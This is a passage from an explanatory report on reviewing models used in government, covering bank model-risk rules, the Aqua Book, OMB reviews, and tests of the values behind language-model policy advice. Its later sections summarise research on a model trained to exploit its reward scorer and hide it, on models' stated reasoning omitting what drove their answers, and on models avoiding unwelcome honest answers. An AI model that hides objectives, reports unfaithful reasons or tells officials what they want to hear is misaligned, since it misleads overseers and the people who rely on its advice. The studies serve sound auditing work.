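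The directive also covers systems made of rules that officials wrote by hand. The American memo excludes these systems, and the EU's Act broadly does too. The exclusion is odd, because a handwritten formula can give dementia too little weight just as a trained one can.

### Effective challenge in banks

Bank regulators have long expected banks to have models challenged before relying on them. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance, SR 11-7, based on the principle of "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve described this as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get them fixed. Effective challenge depends on these reviewers' incentives, competence and influence.

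The regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, or SR 26-2, keeps effective challenge and calls for much the same qualities in those who provide it: expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change, a quality Ofqual's advisory group lacked.

Under the new guidance, model development generally begins with a clear statement of purpose. Before first use, reviewers normally examine the model's conceptual soundness, meaning its main design choices and assumptions, the judgements behind them, and the choice of data. They also compare its outputs with real outcomes, given how the bank uses it. Testing can include alternative assumptions and methods. A bank should consider further analysis if it wants to use a model for a new purpose, and it still needs to validate a model it buys from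 a vendor.

If the rent-aid city followed this procedure, its statement of purpose would read "prevent homelessness among applicants". A reviewer would find that the model predicts eviction filings, ask the developer to justify using filings in place of homelessness, and have someone train a second model on the city's incomplete homelessness records. The reviewer would have the authority to delay the launch until the city chose between the two models.

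The procedure was made for banks, though, and it defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. If a credit model refuses people who would have repaid, the lender loses some profit, which a reviewer should notice. The definition doesn't include the harm to the applicants. An agency that borrows the procedure has to widen the definition to include harm to the people it serves, or its reviewers will look only for harm to the agency.

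The new guidance is also voluntary. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced it, states that a bank won't face supervisory criticism for not complying, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It doesn't cover generative AI, but they plan to ask for public comment on that topic.

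### The Aqua Book

The British government has comparable guidance for the analysis behind its own policies, the Aqua Book, which the Treasury first published in 2015. Three years earlier, the government had cancelled a competition to run trains on the West Coast main line after finding mistakes in how officials had assessed the risk in the bids.

The Aqua Book gives separate responsibilities to the person who commissions an analysis, the analysts who carry it out, and an assurer who checks it independently. The commissioner must make sure the analysts understand the question. The guidance also distinguishes verification, which establishes that a model does what its designers intended, from validation, which establishes that it suits the question. The perfect model of eviction filings passes verification but fails validation, so this distinction describes the city's problem about as clearly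 as anything in these regimes.

The commissioner is usually a policy official, so the procedure returns the choice of goal to someone with the authority to make it. But under the Aqua Book, departments should keep checks in proportion to the risk, so a department that sees a ranking as a minor administrative aid may check it lightly.

### Do the reviews work?

There is some evidence on whether agencies carry out reviews, but very little on whether reviews improve decisions. FedScoop asked 28 federal agencies what they had done by 3 April 2026, the deadline for making high-impact AI meet OMB's requirements or switching it off. The deadline probably had some effect. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the nine compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses and moved four others back to development or retired them. The Labor Department said it had paused or stopped every use that fell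 short.

Other agencies complied by reclassifying systems as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this with a records system, and the Energy Department did it with two uses of Microsoft's Copilot. These changes may have been correct, since neither product obviously decides anything about a person's rights, but they also ended the requirement for a review. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its own inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The Energy Department waived that review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos. DHS and the Justice Department had published no update.

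A completed field doesn't show whether a reviewer objected to a target or to anything else. The earlier cases are discouraging. Allegheny County's ethics reviewers approved a target that the county later dropped, Rotterdam never ran its own bias check, and nobody asked the Australian consultants to judge the home-care model itself.

Banks have practised effective challenge for 15 years, but there seems to be no published comparison of models that went through it with similar models that didn't. The regulators based their 2026 revision on supervisory experience and industry feedback, and the new text cites no study of results. Similar comparisons also seem to be missing for the Aqua Book, Canada's peer reviews and the EU's assessments, which aren't mandatory yet. Green's proposal hasn't been tested as a whole. The case for these procedures therefore rests mostly on the reasoning that a reviewer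 who sees the design, has time and can stop the launch is better placed to catch a wrong target than a caseworker who is given a score.

Governments could test that argument cheaply. An audit office could give review teams the anonymized file for a model with a known flaw, such as the health tool that predicted spending instead of illness. It could then count how many teams objected to the target and check whether they did so more often when the form included a direct question about it.

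### What to get in writing

Before adopting a model, an official should have written answers to these questions. Some go further than the rule they come from.

1. Which recorded outcome does the model predict, and how does it differ from the outcome the programme is meant to change? The AI Act's technical documentation has to include what a system is designed to optimise for, and the Aqua Book's validation compares the model with the question.
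2. Who outside the development team tried to show that the target was wrong, and what changed as a result? This is effective challenge. The OMB's independent review and Canada's peer review are the public-sector versions.
3. How many false alarms does the threshold treat as equal to one missed case, and who approved that? None of the rules described here explicitly requires this figure. The OMB's signed acceptance of risk is a natural place to put it.
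4. Which years, places and rules do the training data come from, and what has changed since? The OMB requires a summary of the data and their fitness for the purpose.
5. Whom could the model harm or overlook, including people missing from the records? Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies to identify the affected groups and the risks to them.
6. What evidence shows that staff make better decisions with the model than without it, measured by the outcome that matters? Green would make this a condition of adoption.
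7. Do staff have the time and authority to depart from the output, and where can they record an objection to the target itself? Article 14 and the Dutch consultation deal with the first part, and the OMB's requirement to collect feedback from users could cover the second.
8. What result or event will make the agency suspend the model, and who will give the order? The OMB requires monitoring for changes in the data and the context of use, and tells agencies to stop using high-impact AI that doesn't meet its minimum practices.

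## Can officials question a language model that gives policy advice?

An official who asks what a risk score predicts can get a short answer, such as "eviction filings". A large language model, the kind of AI system that writes the text in ChatGPT and Gemini, has no such answer because nobody chose a single recorded outcome for it to predict. Officials already use these models to draft rules and sort contracts, and they can also ask one which of several policies is best. The reply will still treat some results as better than others.

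### Where the advice gets its values

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. They then train it further to produce answers that human raters prefer or that follow written principles. Each stage has an objective, but neither objective is a policy goal such as preventing homelessness or spending public money well. The developer, or a contractor who builds a tool on the model, usually adds standing instructions that apply to every conversation, and the official then types a prompt.

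| What shapes the advice | Who controls it | What an official can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer, through the choice of data, raters and principles | Test the model's answers |
| Standing instructions | The developer or contractor | Read and dispute them, if the vendor discloses them |
| The prompt | The official | Read it, rewrite it and publish it |

Suppose an official in the rent-aid city asks a language model how to distribute the city's 100 grants. If the official asks how to prevent the most homelessness per dollar, the answer may favour households whose debts a grant would clear. If the official asks how to help those in greatest need, the answer may favour the heavily indebted household, even though a grant would barely reduce its risk of homelessness. If the official just asks for "the best approach", the model's training and standing instructions determine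 what counts as best, and the official may not realise that there was a choice to make.

### The "munchable" contracts

In 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used a language model to look for contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, wrote a prompt that told the model to label such contracts "munchable". He later put the full prompt online, and ProPublica published parts of it with comments from experts.

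One of the prompt's tests was whether a contract was "directly supporting patient care". The model flagged a contract for internet service as cancelable, which ProPublica attributes to unclear and conflicting instructions. But the label is defensible if the test is taken literally, because internet service supports care only indirectly. The test was flawed, because hospitals need many services of that kind.

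The model also made ordinary mistakes. ProPublica found that it valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. A reviewer could catch that error by opening the contract, but catching the other error required asking what the department needs to run a hospital.

Lavingia said that no contract ended "without human review". He gave staff a list with the munchable contracts at the top, but many people inside the department told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. So it is unclear whether any reviewer questioned the test or only the labels. ProPublica also quoted Lavingia as saying that he "would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says". Two senators asked the department's inspector general to investigate.

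Outsiders could dispute the definition of a dispensable contract because they had the prompt. Brandon Roberts, one of the reporters, told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that the prompt was long, confusing and ambiguous, and that the team also had the results, so they could see where it had gone wrong. But the prompt doesn't reveal everything that decided a label, because how broadly the model applied the word "directly" depended on what it had learned in training.

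### Drafting federal rules

The public knows much less about how agencies prompt the models that help write regulations. ProPublica's reporting in Salon's *Trump administration plans to write regulations using AI* (2026) draws on US Department of Transportation records, meeting notes and interviews with six staff members. The department planned to draft rules with a version of Google's Gemini. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said at a meeting that a draft shouldn't take more than 20 minutes and that "we want good enough". One staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

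In federal rulemaking, an agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments and explains its final decision, and a court can strike down a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, argues that the department's plan goes beyond help with drafting and would give the model the leading role in making policy. A draft settles many questions by default, such as which alternatives to mention and whose costs to count, and a lawyer who proofreads it may leave those choices unchanged.

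Concern was growing by July 2026 that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend, according to *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026). Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, points to a more basic obstacle, which is that agencies don't say which rules AI helped to write and readers can't reliably recognise AI-generated text (abstract in *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026). Someone who wants to challenge a rule because AI helped to write it therefore doesn't know which rule to challenge or what the prompt said.

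AI use may be modest at some agencies. National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that adoption at the Environmental Protection Agency is "much more aspirational than real", with many tools doing routine work such as scheduling and comparing documents. Agencies could easily close the gap that Dooling describes by publishing the prompt, the standing instructions and the model's name and version with each proposed rule. Commenters could then examine them as the reporters examined Lavingia's.

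### Asking in different ways

The easiest way to investigate what a model treats as good is to ask it. The answer can be useful as a list of considerations, but it comes from the same training as the advice and may depend on what the official seems to want to hear. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models choices between tasks and made them carry out the ones they picked. The models tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, even when those answers would help. An official who opens with "we are minded to fund the shelter" may therefore get a less candid answer than one who doesn't mention a preference.

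Officials can learn more by asking the same question many times and changing only details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) describes such tests, including one that reframes a choice between medical programmes. *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses five wordings of each question and also varies the available answers. In one version, the model can answer that the options are equal or that the choice depends on something else.

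Those extra answers can change the conclusion. Suppose the city asks a model 40 times whether families with children or households without a lease should come first. With only two options, the model picks families 26 times, an apparent 65% preference. With the extra options, it picks families 6 times, households without a lease 4 times, and "it depends" 30 times. The first test showed an apparent priority for families because it left out "it depends", a reasonable answer when more information is needed.

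### Fitting a utility function

Björkegren and colleagues inferred the values implied by a Mexican anti-poverty programme from how it ranked households. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did something similar for 23 language models by fitting a utility function, which gives higher numbers to outcomes a model prefers.

1. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property.
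2. They showed a model two events and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated this in both orders to estimate how often the model picked each.
3. They gave each event a bell curve of possible utilities, with mean μ and variance σ², and adjusted the curves to match the choices.
4. They checked how well the fitted numbers predicted the model's choices.

The formula in the third step is

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

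where Φ converts the result into a probability. If two events have means of 1.0 and 0.5 and each has a variance of 0.5, the result is Φ(0.5), so the model should pick the first about 69% of the time.

The method can also produce exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the utility of N units of something is a × ln(N) + b. Suppose the rent-aid city ran the test and found that preventing N cases of homelessness had a utility of ln(N) + 0.4 for families and ln(N) for single adults. The utilities are equal when the number of adults is e^0.4, or about 1.5, times the number of families. The model's choices would then give a family the weight of 1.5 that the council considered earlier, even though the council had not voted for it.

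For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the exchange rates implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. The researchers say the same model might deny valuing one country's people more than another's if asked directly. They also tested 150 US policy proposals and found that the models' preferences clustered together politically, in line with earlier reports of a left-leaning bias. Larger models were more consistent, and the largest gave circular answers (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) in fewer than 1% of the sets of three sampled.

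The models in that study are now old, and a test of newer ones challenges the study's claim of consistency. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 of the original statements and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They had models choose between each version and 30 unrelated statements. If a model prefers a policy that saves 100 people to a new park, it should also prefer one that saves 200 people to the park. A set of seven results passed if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

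On average, only 59.5% of the sets passed. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 80.1% of sets passing when it reasoned before answering. GPT-5.4 scored 58.6%, lower than the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. When asked to compare two versions of a statement directly, the models chose the better one 97% of the time. Consistency was lowest on personal freedom and religion, subjects on which people also disagree.

The test is strict because one small dip in seven results counts as a failure, though most sets did rise overall. It can also be too lenient, because a model that picks the policy over the park equally often, no matter how many people the policy saves, never shows a dip and so passes. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 were notably flat, which may explain some of its high score.

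In experiments using choices between real tasks, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues found that more capable models did have more coherent preferences. The two findings are compatible, since a model could have stable preferences about which work to do and unstable ones about religious freedom. Whether either kind of preference affects the quality of advice is a separate question. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) keeps a writing task the same and changes only whether success leads to something the model's choices rank high or low. It reports a gap between those rankings and the model's behaviour.

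An agency shouldn't treat a published exchange rate as the model's fixed policy. It can run the same kind of test on its own decisions, using the wording its staff use. If the model weights families at 1.5 under one wording and 0.8 under another, the prompt needs to state the weight.

### Foreign-policy scenarios

General preference tests may miss values that matter in a specialist field. For *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 scenarios about international disputes, aid, agreements and alliances, then swapped the countries involved to produce 66,473 questions. Some of the seven models they tested, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All seven showed some bias by country, and often recommended milder action for China and Russia than for the United States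 and the United Kingdom.

The researchers stress that the scenarios have no correct answers. A difference in advice between countries could be sensible if their forces or alliances differ, but an adviser should be able to defend it. Developers have since replaced all the models in that study, so the scores are out of date, but the method of changing one name and keeping the rest of the scenario the same is still useful. The rent-aid city could change the neighbourhood in a case file and see whether the advice changes.

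More recent models have also produced worrying results in a simulated nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. Playing a leader in a game differs from advising a real one, and the setting may encourage confrontation. But an official who asked such a model for options might not notice if withdrawal was missing from the list. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this type of testing to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

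### Searching for a hidden objective

All these tests compare answers, so they may miss an objective that affects advice only in situations nobody thought to test. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it.

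Three teams succeeded. They had access to the training data and to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so they could search the data for suspicious material and study the model's internal activity. The fourth team failed; it could only send the model questions and read its answers.

Most agencies are in the fourth team's position, because they rent access to a model that its developer keeps private. The experiment was small and used an older model, and the teams knew there was something to find. Even so, it gives agencies a reason to ask whether an independent auditor has had deeper access than they have. An auditor's report of finding no hidden objective would be reassuring only if the same methods had found one that was planted deliberately.

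### Why a stated reason is weak evidence

Language models can explain their advice fluently, but the explanation may leave out what produced it. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both models are old, but newer ones aren't necessarily easier to check. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had decreased, meaning that the model's written reasoning had become a less reliable guide to what it was doing.

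Officials' explanations have the same weakness. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, points out that people often can't accurately report what influenced their judgement, and that a claims examiner may not know why she refused an application. For AI, he recommends checking every citation against the record and testing claimed reasons against the system's behaviour in similar cases. An agency can run the second check far more easily on a model than on an examiner, who would remember the original file when shown an altered one.

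Suppose the language model recommends a grant for one family and gives its two children as the reason. The city submits three versions of the file, 50 times each. The model recommends the grant 46 times with the original file, 44 times with the children removed, and 20 times with a different neighbourhood. The recommendation depends little on the children and much more on the neighbourhood, which was not part of the model's explanation. The test doesn't show why the neighbourhood affects the recommendation, or whether it should.

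### A persuasive adviser

An official who doubts the advice can argue with the model, but may be won over by its skill at persuasion rather than by the merits of the advice. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Policy advice is a different task, and being persuasive doesn't make a model wrong. But if a model can make a strong case for almost anything, the fact that it convinced an official is weak evidence that its advice is good.

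This danger differs from automation bias because an official could question a model for an hour and still adopt the model's framing of the goal. She could first write down her own goal and priorities, then ask the model for the best case for each option in separate conversations. An agency could also have a colleague who hasn't seen the exchange check the facts behind the recommendation.

### Could AI make trade-offs clearer?

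Caputo argues that language models could make government easier to question. Agencies already bury their choices in documents that few people can read. Changing one number in the US air-quality standard for fine particles recently took three years, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page preamble. He proposes that agencies publish AI-written explanations of what a rule changes, whom it affects and what the alternatives were, with links to the evidence. Legislators' staff could query the full record in plain language.

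He accepts that some choices, such as how to weigh drug safety against patients' access to new drugs, depend on values that no technical system can settle. He calls it "values laundering" when AI appears to settle them anyway. He argues that in these cases AI should set out the trade-offs, identify who would gain and who would lose, and leave the decision to democratic institutions.

His example is the discount rate, which sets how much less a future benefit counts than a present one. A safety rule might cost $600 million now and save 100 lives 20 years from now. If the agency values each life at $12 million, the benefit is $1.2 billion before discounting. At a rate of 2% a year, it is worth about $808 million today and the rule passes. At 7%, it is worth about $310 million and the rule fails. A language model could find the rate in an appendix and report that the rule passes only if the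 rate is below about 3.5%. A legislator's assistant can check that with a calculator, without having to trust the model or its explanation of itself.

A language model could do similar work for the rent-aid city. It could read the notes, which the risk score doesn't use, in all 1,000 applications and list the families who will leave as soon as the landlord asks. Staff could check a sample of the files. But somebody would first have to ask which households the eviction model misses, or give the language model a task broad enough for it to find them without being asked.

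Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, objects that Caputo assumes agencies display the reasoning they actually used. Broughel argues that if officials have already decided for political reasons, AI will help them write a better justification. Caputo replies in a note to the essay that courts, Congress and the public could use AI to examine agencies' decisions for themselves, though he agrees that legal reform is probably also necessary. He recognises that an agency could instruct its explanatory chatbot to play up a rule's benefits, and suggests a legal duty to present credible alternatives with the strongest arguments for each, and independent checks on a sample of the chatbot's answers.

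Caputo also wants the official record to include a "Model and System Dossier" documenting each AI system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. The agency would have to explain how it set any parameter that reflects a value judgement, such as an acceptable error rate. Courts would then defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly. Caputo says he would be proved wrong if the cost of auditing grew as fast as the complexity of the systems, which would make the dossier another layer of paperwork.

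An experiment could test the rest of his case. Researchers would give legislative staff the record of a proposed rule that contains a doubtful assumption and would harm a group the summary doesn't mention. One group of staff would have only the agency's documents, a second would also have a neutral AI assistant, and a third would have an assistant that the agency had instructed to favour the rule. If Caputo is right, staff with the neutral assistant should find both problems more often and faster than staff with the documents alone. The third group's results would show how much of that benefit remains when the agency writes the instructions. To answer Broughel, researchers would also have to follow real rules and see whether agencies change them after somebody exposes a bad assumption.
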